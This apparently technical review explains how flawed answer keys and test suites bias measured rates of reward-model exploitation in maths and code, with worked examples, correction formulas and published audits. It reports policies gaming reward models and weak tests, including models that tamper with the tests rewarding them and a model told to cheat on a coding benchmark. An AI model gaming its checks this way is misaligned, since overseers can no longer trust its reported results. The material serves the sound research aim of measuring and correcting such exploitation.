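# Imperfect Answer Keys and Test Suites in Measurements of Reward Model Exploitation

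## How mathematics and code are used to measure reward model exploitation

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores how good a response to a prompt is. Developers of language models train reward models because much of what they want from a response, such as helpfulness, is hard to test with a program. Usually, people compare pairs of responses, the reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and developers then use its score in place of human judgement. Researchers call the language model that writes the responses the policy.

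A developer can use the reward model's score in two ways. Best-of-N draws N responses to the same prompt and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Because the score is an imperfect measure of quality, both methods tend to find responses that score well without being good. The exploitation rate, e, is the share of the outputs the reward model accepts or selects that are wrong.

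To measure e, researchers need a separate check on each output, called the gold, which they treat as the truth. In mathematics this is usually an answer key plus a program that compares answers, and in programming it is a test suite. Studies report the measured rate, ê, which is the share of those outputs that the gold rejects. Because the gold is sometimes wrong too, ê can differ from e.

### How the score can rise while quality falls

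Suppose a reward model's score equals true quality plus an independent error. Picking the highest of many scores then selects partly for quality and partly for errors that raise the score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) works this out for normally distributed quality and error. Expected quality rises with the score at the rate Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)), so with equal variances it rises half as much as the score. In this model, the highest scores tend to overstate quality, but selecting for a higher score never lowers expected quality.

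"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports experiments in which a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judges. Smaller reward models were trained on its labels, and policies were then optimised against the smaller models. The larger model's score, called the gold score, rose at first and later fell. For best-of-N sampling it followed R = d(a − b·d), where R is the gold score relative to its starting value, a and b are fitted constants, and d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised and original policies' output distributions. The gold score therefore peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning the gold score also rose and then fell, but it followed R = d(a − b·log d).

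Errors at the top of the score range explain how such a fall can happen. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the accuracy of best-of-N depends only on how often responses at each score rank are correct, with more weight on the highest ranks as N grows. At N = 64, about half of the selected responses come from the top 1% of scores. If the errors are Gaussian with constant spread, accuracy keeps improving as N grows. If they are heavy-tailed (rare errors are enormous), the highest scores eventually become unrelated to quality, and selection does no better than a random pick. If the errors are largest on bad responses, selection can end up worse than random. In one simulation of this last case, the reward model's rank accuracy was still 0.828, so good average accuracy does not rule out the problem.

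### Why the measurements moved to answer keys and tests

Gao and colleagues used a learned model as the gold standard because human labels are expensive. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) also uses a learned gold standard, a reward model with 70 billion parameters, for proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. But two learned models may make the same errors. If both overrate long answers, a policy that pads its answers scores well on both, and the exploitation does not appear in the data.

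Checking responses against an answer key or test suite takes few resources, works on every sample, and does not depend on the reward model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) uses these checks only for measurement. It takes existing benchmarks with checkable answers, including MATH (competition problems) and MBPP Plus (short Python tasks), collects 32 responses per prompt, and tests whether the responses a reward model scores highest are correct. The same approach works for reinforcement learning. In *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), policies trained against two existing kinds of reward model for mathematical reasoning received rapidly rising rewards while their accuracy declined and their text grew repetitive.

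An early example of this pattern comes from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), in which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from a fine-tuned GPT-3 model, labelled each solution by its final answer alone, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the label. At test time they sampled many solutions and returned the one the verifier scored highest. *V-STaR* (2024) describes the verifier as an outcome-supervised reward model and the selection step as best-of-k. With 6-billion-parameter models and 100 samples per problem, this method slightly beat a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. Accuracy improved up to 400 samples per problem, then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a wider search eventually finds adversarial solutions that fool the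 verifier.

That curve was measured with the same answer key that had supplied the verifier's training labels. Both the labels and the measurement counted a solution as correct even if it reached the right number by bad reasoning, so the result could not reveal this kind of exploitation.

In a more recent study, Gui and colleagues also used the checker to judge correctness. On GSM8K and MATH, with four reward models that saw both question and answer, they found no statistically supported decline in accuracy up to N = 256, which is below the N at which accuracy peaked in Cobbe's study. They also reanalysed the public pools of 32 responses, pairing 13 reward models with five tasks. In six of the 65 pairs, the top-scoring eighth of responses was correct less often than the average response, and all six involved the Python tasks. With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy was highest at N = 2 and had fallen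 5.9 percentage points by N = 32. A test suite determined correctness on the Python tasks, so the conclusion that the problem is concentrated in code depends on how accurate the tests are.

### One mathematics item and one code item

In one GSM8K problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, and the task is to find how many each person eats. The reference answer is 6, which is 96 cookies divided by 16 people.

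The checker first extracts the final answer from the response, often by looking for a marker such as a box. It then normalises what it found, so that "6 cookies" and "6.0" both become 6, and compares the result with the reference. An error can enter at each of these points:

- **Wrong reference.** The key itself may be mistaken. Cobbe and colleagues had contractors re-solve the problems and repaired or discarded those in dispute. In a second round on a smaller subset, 1.7% of problems still produced disagreement.
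- **Extraction.** The program may pick up the wrong number. A response that mentions 6 along the way and concludes 8 passes a careless extractor, and a correct response without the expected marker may fail a strict one.
- **Comparison.** The program may not recognise two forms of the same answer. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, give the example of "3 hours" against "180 minutes". A loose numerical tolerance errs the other way and lets a nearby wrong value through.
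- **Lucky answer.** Someone who divides the 24 cookies of one batch by the four batches also gets 6.

Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, shows how much the extraction step can matter. He planted faults in a mathematics checker and gave it 120 wrong responses per run. A version that accepted the first number anywhere in the text passed 100 of them. Requiring an explicit final-answer marker cut this to 28, and stricter number parsing cut it to zero. Because Ray planted the faults and generated the responses to trigger them, the figures illustrate a mechanism but are weak evidence of how common such faults are.

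A code item might ask for a function that returns the number of vowels in a word. The checker extracts the program from the response, runs it on a list of inputs under a time limit, and compares each returned value with the expected one. The program passes only if every test passes. Suppose the suite has two tests, "banana" with the expected value 3 and "sky" with 0.

A program that counts only the letter "a" passes both tests because there are too few to expose the error. A program that treats "y" as a vowel fails on "sky", although the task doesn't specify whether "y" counts. Correct programs also fail when the expected values come from a faulty reference solution. Extraction fails when the program's function name differs from the one the checker looks for, and comparison fails when the checker accepts printed text in place of a returned value. A program that stores the expected outputs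 for known inputs and computes nothing is the closest equivalent to a lucky answer. In a small trial, Ray gave 16 wrong and 4 correct programs to a checker that ran only visible tests and accepted printed output, and all 20 passed. Only the 4 correct programs passed a checker that used hidden tests and required exact return values.

For larger tasks, developers often build the test suite automatically from a maintainer's change to a real code repository. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) uses such suites as a training reward and keeps a suite only if it fails on the repository before the change and passes after it. The team notes that this check does not ensure that the tests match the written task. Some of the suites it examined tested functions unrelated to the task description, and some hard-coded a typo as the expected output, so a solution with the correct spelling would fail.

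### Counting the errors

Each output is either correct or wrong, and the answer key or test suite either accepts or rejects it, so the quantities measured here all come from four counts. The figures below are invented for illustration and describe 1,000 outputs that a reward model selected.

| | Gold accepts | Gold rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output is correct | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Output is wrong | 20 | 380 | 400 |
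| Total | 560 | 440 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate, α, is the share of wrong outputs that the gold accepts (20 of 400, or 5%). The false negative rate, β, is the share of correct outputs that it rejects (60 of 600, or 10%). The wrong-pass share, w, is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong (20 of 560, or 3.6%). The true exploitation rate is 40%, but the measured rate is 44% because the gold wrongly rejects 60 outputs and wrongly accepts only 20.

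Many papers use "false positive rate" for w, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, which can differ greatly from α, the share of wrong outputs that are accepted. If α stays at 5% and β at 10%, but only 100 of the 1,000 outputs are correct, the same checker accepts 90 correct outputs and 45 wrong ones, and w rises to 33%. Ray reports α and gives the denominators. Other papers report precision, which is 1 − w, and recall, which is 1 − β. Huang and colleagues find that rule-based mathematics checkers reach a precision above 99% and an average recall of 86%, so w is below 1% and β is 14%. Calculating α from these figures also requires the share of outputs that were correct.

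### Yardstick or reward

So far the checker has mostly been used to grade outputs that a policy produced while optimising against a learned reward model. The policy gets no signal from the checker in this setup, so a mistake in the checker changes ê but not the policy.

The same answer checker or test suite can also be the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the policy trains directly on the checker's output instead of a learned reward model's score. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using boxed mathematical answers and programming-contest tests this way and calls such rule-based checks resistant to manipulation. A few weeks later, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reported leaving learned reward models out of reasoning training because large-scale reinforcement learning tended to exploit them. Much of the recent evidence on checker errors therefore comes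 from runs in which the checker was the reward.

When a checker wrongly accepts an output during training, the training reinforces that output. In some runs in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the checker accepted more outputs over time while fewer were correct. In runs from another starting condition, both numbers rose together, so a flawed checker does not always lead to this result. Researchers can tell these cases apart only with another check that is not used in training. Huang and colleagues compared the training reward with the verdicts of GPT-4o, a separate language model. *Countdown-Code* (2026) uses arithmetic puzzles in which the model being trained can tamper with the test that rewards it, while a hidden check against the original problem records whether its answer is correct. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) uses the same puzzles and defines reward hacking as the gap between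 the test reward and the reward from the hidden check.

A checker's error rate in evaluation does not carry over to its use as a training reward. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) observe that nearly all published error rates come from fixed sets of outputs, whereas a policy's outputs keep changing as it learns. They suspect that such audits understate how many exploitable false positives a trained policy will produce, but note that nobody has measured this directly.

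Researchers disagree about how far to trust these checkers. *Countdown-Code* argues that answer matching in mathematics is nearly the same as the true goal and leaves no loophole to exploit. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) calls mathematics and code verifiers exact. But the Qwen Team holds that every verifier is only a proxy for what people intended. Part of this dispute is about what "correct" means.

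### What "correct" means

"Correct" can mean that an output's final result is right or that the solution behind the result is sound, and the choice of meaning determines which cell of the table the output falls into. The solution that divides 24 cookies by four batches is correct under the first meaning, so the checker rightly accepts it, but it is a false positive under the second. Gupta and Joshi make the same point about RLVR, where the designer usually intends to reward the right final answer.

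An answer key can count a reward model's correct score as an error. In an example from Cobbe and colleagues, the verifier gave a low score to a solution with the right final answer but faulty reasoning. They list this as a false negative, but also say that the low score was correct. In code, tests of a repository check only its final state. The Qwen Team notes that a policy can pass them by finding the original fix and copying it. The resulting program may work perfectly, so under the first meaning nothing is wrong.

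Outside mathematics and code, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how well checking a decision identifies the more faithful explanation for it. They used access-control rules simple enough for a program to compute which reasons determine each decision to allow or block a request. A check on the decision alone ranked the less faithful of two explanations higher 50.4% of the time, no better than chance. An answer key has the same limitation when used to study a reward model that scores reasoning, because it accepts a flawed solution whenever the final number is right, even though the reward model should reject it.

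## How a wrong gold label changes the measured exploitation rate

The size and direction of the gap between the measured exploitation rate, ê, and the true rate, e, depend on e and on the gold labels' two error rates. The arithmetic below assumes the gold labels are used only for measurement, not as the training reward.

### From the true rate to the measured rate

Take all the outputs that a reward model accepts, or that best-of-N selects. A share e of them are wrong, and the gold rejects a share 1 − α of those. The other 1 − e are correct, and the gold rejects a share β of them by mistake. Adding the two kinds of rejection gives the measured rate:

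ê = e(1 − α) + (1 − e)β

In the earlier example of 1,000 selected outputs, e was 0.40, α was 0.05 and β was 0.10. The formula gives 0.38 + 0.06 = 0.44, which matches the 440 rejections in the table.

The formula is true by definition as long as α and β describe this pool of outputs. It may not hold if a researcher takes α from an audit that ran the same test suite on a different collection of wrong programs.

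Solving for e gives:

e = (ê − β) / (1 − α − β)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, named after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen's 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Here a wrong output corresponds to the disease and a rejection by the gold to a positive test. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply the correction to judges (language models that mark other models' answers) and write it in terms of accuracy (1 − e).

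The denominator, 1 − α − β, is Youden's index, which also scales the learning signal when a noisy checker is used as a training reward. It equals 1 for a perfect gold. At 0 the gold rejects correct and wrong outputs equally often, so ê contains no information about e and the correction divides by zero.

### Errors that cancel

Suppose the true exploitation rate e is 0.20, and the gold labels mark 30% of wrong outputs as correct (α = 0.30) but never mark a correct output as wrong (β = 0). Of 1,000 accepted outputs, 200 are wrong and 60 of those are labeled correct, so the measured rate ê is 0.14. If β is 0.075 instead, 60 of the 800 correct outputs are also labeled wrong, and ê returns to 0.20. The measured rate then equals the true rate, although 120 of the gold labels are wrong.

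A researcher who checked only the total would find nothing wrong with these gold labels. But the two errors cancel only when e = β/(α + β), which is 0.20 in this case. If further optimisation doubles e to 0.40, the same labels give a measured rate of 0.325. The measured change is always 1 − α − β times the true change in e, here 0.625.

Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge with α = 0.30 and β = 0.10 overstates accuracy when true accuracy is below 0.75 and understates it above that point. The measured exploitation rate ê is therefore too low when more than a quarter of the accepted outputs are wrong, and too high when fewer are. An imperfect gold label thus tends to make a sound reward model look somewhat exploitable and a badly exploited one look better than it is.

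### Trends and rankings

Researchers often care less about the level of e than about whether it rises as optimisation continues, or which of two reward models has the lower rate. Errors that change between measurements can seriously distort either comparison, whereas a constant bias would do little harm.

Suppose a policy's true accuracy falls from 0.60 to 0.50 during optimisation, and β is 0. If α stays at 0.30, measured accuracy falls from 0.72 to 0.65, a smaller decline than the real one. If optimisation also raises α to 0.45, measured accuracy after training is 0.725, and the measurement no longer shows a decline.

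Wrong gold labels can also reverse the ranking of two reward models. For example, reward model A has a true exploitation rate of 0.20, but the gold labels miss half of the wrong outputs it accepts, so its measured rate is 0.10. Reward model B has a lower true rate of 0.15, and the gold labels catch 90% of the wrong outputs it accepts, so its measured rate is 0.135 and it looks worse than A.

| Case | True e | α | β | Measured ê |
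|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold misses wrong outputs only | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Both errors, cancelling | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.075 | 0.20 |
| Policy before optimisation | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.28 |
| After optimisation, α unchanged | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.35 |
| After optimisation, α higher | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.275 |
| Reward model A | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Reward model B | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.135 |

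These numbers are invented, but a reversal of this kind has occurred in real data. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, with the language model Mistral Large as the judge. Gemma's true accuracy was 0.048 higher than Qwen's, but according to the judge's raw verdicts it was 0.127 lower.

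The judge's Youden index was about 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, so its error rates depended heavily on which model's answers it was marking. When Fiedler applied the Rogan–Gladen correction with one set of error rates for both models, the estimated difference moved further from the truth, to −0.330, with a 95% interval of −0.493 to −0.194. The corrected interval was about three times as wide as the raw one but still lay entirely on the wrong side of zero.

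Rule-based answer checkers and test suites usually have a much higher index than this judge did, so they are unlikely to produce a reversal this large. But a correction that assumes the same error rates for every system is wrong whenever the gold labels' error rates differ between the systems being compared.

### Why α can be higher among accepted outputs

There is reason to expect α to differ between reward models, and to rise as a policy optimises against one, because developers often label a reward model's training data with the same kind of gold that later measures its exploitation. If wrong programs of a certain kind pass the test suite, they are labelled correct, and the reward model can learn to score them highly. Unusually many of the wrong outputs it accepts will then also pass the tests.

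The size of the effect depends on how much more readily the reward model accepts wrong programs that pass the tests than ones that fail them. Suppose the tests pass 50 of 1,000 wrong programs, so α over all wrong programs is 5%. Suppose also that the reward model accepts 60% of those 50, because it learned to from its labels, and 10% of the other 950. It then accepts 30 + 95 = 125 wrong programs, 30 of which pass the tests. Among accepted wrong programs, α is therefore 24%, almost five times the 5% that an audit of the test suite would find.

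In the extreme case, the reward model always agrees with the gold. Every wrong output it accepts then passes the gold, so α is 1 and the measured exploitation rate ê is 0, no matter how many of the accepted outputs are wrong.

Cobbe and colleagues used the same answer key to label training data for their grade-school mathematics verifier and to measure its accuracy. Even with separate labels, a reward model and its evaluation can share errors. A reward model trained on human preferences, for example, may favour programs that handle ordinary inputs but not unusual ones, and a test suite with few unusual inputs would pass those programs too.

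The bias can also run the other way. A reward model that evaluates the reasoning might reject the lucky guesses that an answer key accepts. Then α would be lower among outputs the reward model accepts than among wrong outputs in general, and an audit of the gold labels would overstate how much their errors distort the measured exploitation rate.

Evidence on how α changes as policies improve comes mostly from checks weaker than an answer key. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of a verifier that judged answers without a reference answer. Its true negative rate (1 − α) fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the model that produced the answers got stronger. If e stayed at 0.20 and β were 0, that change alone would cut ê from 0.136 to 0.034. The true negative rate of an answer key should fall much less, because comparing an answer with a key does not depend on how convincing the answer looks.

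A direct test of the shared-label argument would train two reward models on the same outputs, one with labels from weak tests and one with labels from strong tests, and compare α among the wrong outputs each accepts. No such experiment appears to have been published, so the argument rests on reasoning about the mechanism.

### When few outputs are correct

The wrong-pass share, w, rises as correct outputs become rarer. If a is the accuracy of the outputs that reach the gold, then:

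w = (1 − a)α / [(1 − a)α + a(1 − β)]

A test suite with an α of 0.05 and a β of 0 passes 5% of wrong outputs and all correct ones. If 60% of the outputs are correct, about 3% of those that pass are wrong. If only 5% are correct, then out of 1,000 outputs, 50 correct ones and an average of 47.5 wrong ones pass, so about 49% of those that pass are wrong. Two studies whose tests have the same α and β can therefore report very different "false positive rates" if both use the term for w, the share of passing outputs that are wrong, and one of them used harder problems.

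Published results fit this pattern. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic and manual marking of mathematical solutions and found that false positives were more common on harder benchmarks. The gap between automatic and manual accuracy persisted at every number of samples per problem. Harder problems may also raise α, so the base rate may not be the only cause.

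A low base rate of correct attempts also makes the shared-label problem worse. If a developer uses these tests to label a policy's attempts at very hard problems, and only 5% of the attempts are correct, then about half of the reward model's "correct" training examples are wrong.

### The ceiling on best-of-N

The same arithmetic limits how accurate best-of-N can become, except that the relevant errors are now the reward model's own. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, derive the limit as background to PRISM, their method for training reward models that accept fewer wrong reasoning steps. Let p be the chance that one sample is correct, and let α_R and β_R be the reward model's false positive and false negative rates. The derivation then has four steps:

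1. The reward model accepts a single sample with probability q = p(1 − β_R) + (1 − p)α_R.
2. It accepts at least one of N samples with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N.
3. If it accepts any, best-of-N returns one of those, which is correct with probability p(1 − β_R)/q.
4. If it rejects all N, best-of-N returns a rejected sample, which is correct with probability pβ_R/(1 − q).

Overall accuracy is the average of the last two probabilities, weighted by how often each case arises. As N grows, the chance that the reward model rejects everything shrinks towards zero and accuracy approaches p(1 − β_R)/q. If the reward model never rejects a correct output, the limit is:

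p / [p + (1 − p)α_R]

With p = 0.5 and α_R = 0.2, the ceiling is 83%. With p = 0.05 and α_R = 0.05, it is 51%, which is 100% minus the 49% of wrong passes above.

The proof assumes that the reward model outputs only yes or no, that the samples are drawn independently from one policy, that N is large, and that q is not close to zero. Real reward models usually give graded scores, and Gui and colleagues showed that accuracy at large N then depends on the highest-ranked responses instead.

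When a reward model makes false positives, its false negatives lower the ceiling on best-of-N accuracy, because it accepts fewer correct samples and just as many wrong ones. With p = 0.5 and α_R = 0.2, raising β_R from 0 to 0.4 lowers the ceiling from 83% to 75%. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that false positives cap best-of-N while false negatives only slow it down, but this is true of false negatives only when α_R is 0.

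Measuring such a run with an imperfect gold adds another error. In the case with a 51% ceiling, e is about 0.49. If α among the selected outputs is 0.30 and β is 0, ê is 0.34 and measured accuracy is 66%, so the measured curve would rise well above the true ceiling.

### Sampling until a test passes

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured a ceiling of this kind on Python tasks without a learned reward model. A policy wrote programs until one passed a test suite, which was not used in training. They then measured correctness with a larger test suite.

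The tasks came from HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many hidden tests to the HumanEval and MBPP benchmarks. The researchers selected programs using the original tests and counted a program as a false positive if it passed those but failed the extended tests. They collected at least 200 samples per HumanEval+ task and 50 per MBPP+ task for each model. For Command Light, a weak model that often produced no passing programs, they collected 1,000 per HumanEval+ task.

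The researchers then estimated how accurate each model would be with unlimited attempts, which is the probability that a program is correct given that it passed the original tests (1 − w). Weaker models had lower values. Even with unlimited attempts, several of them were less accurate than GPT-4o, the strongest model in the comparison, was with a single attempt. The least thorough tests caused most of the effect. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval+ tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP+ tasks that the researchers kept, more than one in ten programs that passed the original tests were wrong.

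They suggest that weaker models understand the tasks less well and write fragile programs that exploit gaps in the tests. Some of this pattern would appear anyway, because a model that writes fewer correct programs has a higher w at the same α.

Passes on later attempts were also less trustworthy, even though each attempt is independent of the last. Models solve the easy tasks within a few attempts, so the tasks still unsolved after many attempts are mostly hard ones, on which a pass is more often a fluke.

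A small model in the paper's appendix shows the mechanism. It uses values observed for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+:

- 58% of tasks are easy, and the model solves them 87% of the time.
- 42% are hard, and the model solves them 13% of the time.
- The original tests never reject a correct program and pass 25% of wrong ones.

With these values, a program that passes on the first attempt is wrong 16% of the time, compared with 42% for one that passes on the second and 58% for one that passes on the third. With unlimited attempts, every task eventually yields a pass, but only about 72% of the final programs are correct.

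The researchers also assigned a penalty to wrong programs that pass. When that penalty was four times the value of a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they reported, even ignoring the cost of computing power. If the penalty is high enough, the best choice is to make no attempts. False positives rose steeply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models, and the researchers could not explain why.

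These results depend on the accuracy of the extended tests, which serve as the ground truth. Stroebl and colleagues argue that if the extended tests miss any wrong programs, the true gaps are even wider than the ones they found. But extended tests can also reject correct programs, which would inflate the gaps. Gupta and Joshi cite an inspection of MBPP programs that passed the original tests but failed extended ones, which found that only about half were wrong. Stroebl and colleagues removed tasks where the extended tests seemed unreliable, including 28 where every program that passed the original tests, from every model, failed the extended ones. They also note that some tasks don't specify how to handle unusual inputs. One program in their sample failed because it raised an error when given an empty list, while the tests expected it to return an empty list.

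Their experiment comes closest to being evidence for the shared-label argument. They point out that the gaps would not have shown up if the original tests had been used both to select programs and to benchmark the models. Each model would then have scored 100% on every task where it eventually found a passing program.

### Correcting the rate by inspecting a sample

Researchers rarely know α and β for the outputs their reward model accepted. To estimate them directly, they would need a collection of accepted outputs that they already knew to be wrong. It is easier to start from the gold's verdicts:

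1. Run the gold on every accepted output and record ê.
2. Inspect a random sample of the passes by hand, and record w, the share that are wrong.
3. Inspect a random sample of the failures, and record v, the share that were in fact correct.

Wrong outputs are either passes that should have failed or failures that deserved to fail, so:

e = (1 − ê)w + ê(1 − v)

In the earlier pool of 1,000 outputs, the gold labels passed 560, of which 20 were wrong (w = 3.6%), and failed 440, of which 60 were correct (v = 13.6%). The formula gives 0.02 + 0.38 = 0.40, which is the true rate.

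Both samples matter, because a researcher who inspects only the failures, perhaps to confirm that the apparent exploitation is real, can only revise the estimate downwards. Inspecting failures is still important, especially in mathematics. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 answers that checkers had rejected, 38.5% of which were correct. If v were 0.385 and there were no wrong passes, a measured rate of 0.20 would mean a true rate of about 0.12.

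Inspecting passes can also correct the reversed ranking of reward models A and B, because 11.1% of A's passes are wrong, compared with 1.7% of B's. But inspecting 100 passes per reward model would not be enough. Even if the gold label never rejected a correct output and ê were known exactly, the 95% interval for the difference in e would run from about −0.01 to 0.11, which includes zero. With 400 passes each, the interval narrows to about 0.02 to 0.08.

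The method relies on accurate inspection. An inspector who overlooks unusual inputs that the tests omit will underestimate w. Inspectors also have to apply the study's definition of "correct", whether that is a right final answer or sound reasoning.

Values of w and v do not carry over to other runs either, because both depend on how many outputs were correct. A w of 3% measured on a policy with 60% accuracy is a poor guide to w for the same policy on problems where it succeeds 5% of the time. Lee and colleagues show this in a simulation that fixed a judge's α and β, held true accuracy at 0.5, and varied the accuracy in the hand-labelled set between 0.25 and 0.75. The estimate based on w and v was biased whenever the two accuracies differed, but the Rogan–Gladen estimate was not.

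That result favours borrowing α and β rather than w and v, provided that α and β are stable. In an exploitation study, optimisation against the reward model may change them, so it is safer to inspect a fresh sample from each policy and each reward model at each stage of optimisation that the study compares.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

A corrected rate inherits uncertainty from the hand labels as well as from ê. For the Rogan–Gladen correction, Lee and colleagues give an approximate variance which, written in terms of exploitation, is:

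Var(e) ≈ [ê(1 − ê)/n + e²α(1 − α)/m₁ + (1 − e)²β(1 − β)/m₀] / (1 − α − β)²

Here n is the number of outputs checked against the gold, m₁ the number of hand-labelled wrong outputs used to estimate α, and m₀ the number of hand-labelled correct outputs used to estimate β. Because of the denominator, a gold with a low Youden index magnifies every source of noise.

Suppose ê is 0.14 on 1,000 outputs, β is known to be 0, and α is estimated at 0.30 from 50 hand-labelled wrong outputs. The corrected rate is 0.20, with a 95% interval of about 0.15 to 0.25. The uncorrected interval around ê, about 0.12 to 0.16, is narrower but misses the true value. In a simulation with a judge whose α was 0.30 and β was 0.10, Lee and colleagues found that uncorrected 95% intervals almost never contained the true accuracy, while corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time.

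Prediction-powered inference reaches a corrected rate without estimating α or β at all. A researcher applies the gold to a large set of outputs and labels a small random sample from the same source by hand. On the small sample, the researcher measures how far the gold's average verdict is from the truth, and adds that difference to ê:

e = ê (large set) + [true rate (small sample) − ê (small sample)]

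For example, the gold rejects 14% of 1,000 outputs. Of a further 200 outputs, the gold rejects 28 and inspectors find 40 wrong. The difference is 0.20 − 0.14 = 0.06, and adding it to the first 14% again gives an estimate of 0.20. The 95% interval is about ±0.04, compared with about ±0.055 for the 200 hand labels alone, so the gold's verdicts on the 1,000 outputs have added information.

If the gold is poor, its verdicts add noise instead. A later version, PPI++, multiplies the gold's contribution by a weight chosen to minimise the variance. As the gold gets worse, the weight falls towards zero and the estimate approaches the average of the hand labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found PPI++ more efficient than Rogan–Gladen for yes-or-no verdicts, according to Fiedler. In Fiedler's biology comparison, with separate hand labels for each model, PPI++ got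 the direction of the gap right but estimated it at 0.149, when the true gap was 0.048. Its 95% interval started at 0.059, so it excluded the true gap.

Hand labels can also give a more precise estimate on their own than when used to correct a weak gold. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when a Rogan–Gladen estimate has lower variance than an estimate from the same hand labels alone. If α and β are equal, both must be below about 15%. None of the seven language-model judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a set of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, met the condition.

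Exploitation studies usually draw many outputs from each prompt, and a test suite with a gap will misjudge many of them together. Treating the outputs as independent makes the interval around the exploitation rate too narrow. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had similarly grouped data when it used a language model to decide whether pairs of comments from reviews of the same paper were similar. It estimated the classifier's error rates from 164 hand-labelled pairs. To get an interval, it resampled the 82 papers 10,000 times, each time drawing new error rates and repeating the Rogan–Gladen correction. Resampling whole prompts, with all their outputs, would serve the same purpose in an exploitation study.

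The Rogan–Gladen correction also fails when the measured rate is very low. If ê is below β, the formula returns a negative number, which the review study replaced with zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a more serious case, in which a language-model judge reported no defects in a batch of conversations with transaction agents, but human reviewers confirmed 23. When the measured rate is zero, the formula can only return zero or less, whatever the judge's error rates are. The same is true when ê is zero in an exploitation study, so putting a limit on e requires inspecting passes by hand. If 100 randomly chosen passes contain no wrong output, the true rate is probably below about 3%.

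## Audits of code test suites that accept wrong programs

Several research groups have measured how often wrong programs pass test suites, and their figures differ widely. For SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark they have audited most, the lowest figure is 7.6%, the share of a policy's passing programs that were wrong. The highest is 57.8%, the share of tasks on which a language model instructed to cheat got a wrong program past the tests.

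### How a wrong program passes

Suppose the task is to write a Python function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list, returns None if there isn't one, and leaves the list unchanged. A policy submits this:

```python
def second_largest(numbers):
    numbers.sort()
    return numbers[-2]
```

The suite checks that [3, 1, 2] gives 2 and that [10, 40, 20] gives 20. The program sorts the list and returns the next-to-last element, so it passes both tests.

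Given [5, 5, 3], however, the program returns 5 instead of 3, because it does not skip the repeated 5. A suite with more inputs might include a list like that. Given [7], the program crashes, because the list has no next-to-last element. Whoever writes the suite has to think of this edge case. The program also reorders the caller's list. More inputs would not reveal this error, because the tests check only the returned value.

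Even for the repeated maximum, the kind of input matters more than the number of tests. If a generator draws lists of five random digits, about 23% of them have a repeated maximum, and ten such tests miss the error only about 7% of the time. If it draws five numbers between one and a million, about one list in 400,000 has a repeated maximum, so a thousand tests would almost certainly miss the error.

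### Adding inputs to short tasks

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced EvalPlus, a tool that automatically finds inputs that expose wrong programs. Liu and colleagues applied it to HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks with a few tests each. EvalPlus starts with inputs written by a language model and generates many more by making small changes, such as altering a number or removing an element from a list. It then runs the candidate program and the reference solution on every input and marks the candidate wrong if any output differs. Liu and colleagues used the tests for evaluation and did not train any models on them.

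*Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, reports that the extended suite, HumanEval+, has 81 times as many tests as the original. Another survey, *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2023), reports that pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes, fell by up to 15% on HumanEval+ across 14 models. With one sample per task, a 15% fall means that at least 15% of the programs that passed the original tests failed the longer suite. If the longer suite is correct, that share is the wrong-pass share, w.

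Most of the added inputs were redundant. Liu and colleagues also produced a version 47 times smaller than HumanEval+ that was about as effective.

Comparing outputs carries over any error in the reference solution, and Liu and colleagues found faulty reference solutions in HumanEval. The comparison would also miss the reordered list in the example above, because both programs return the same number.

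EvalPlus later extended the MBPP tasks in the same way. Stroebl and colleagues used the resulting suite, MBPP+, as one of their two sources of ground truth, and other researchers have compared it with plain MBPP as a training reward.

### Attacking repository tasks

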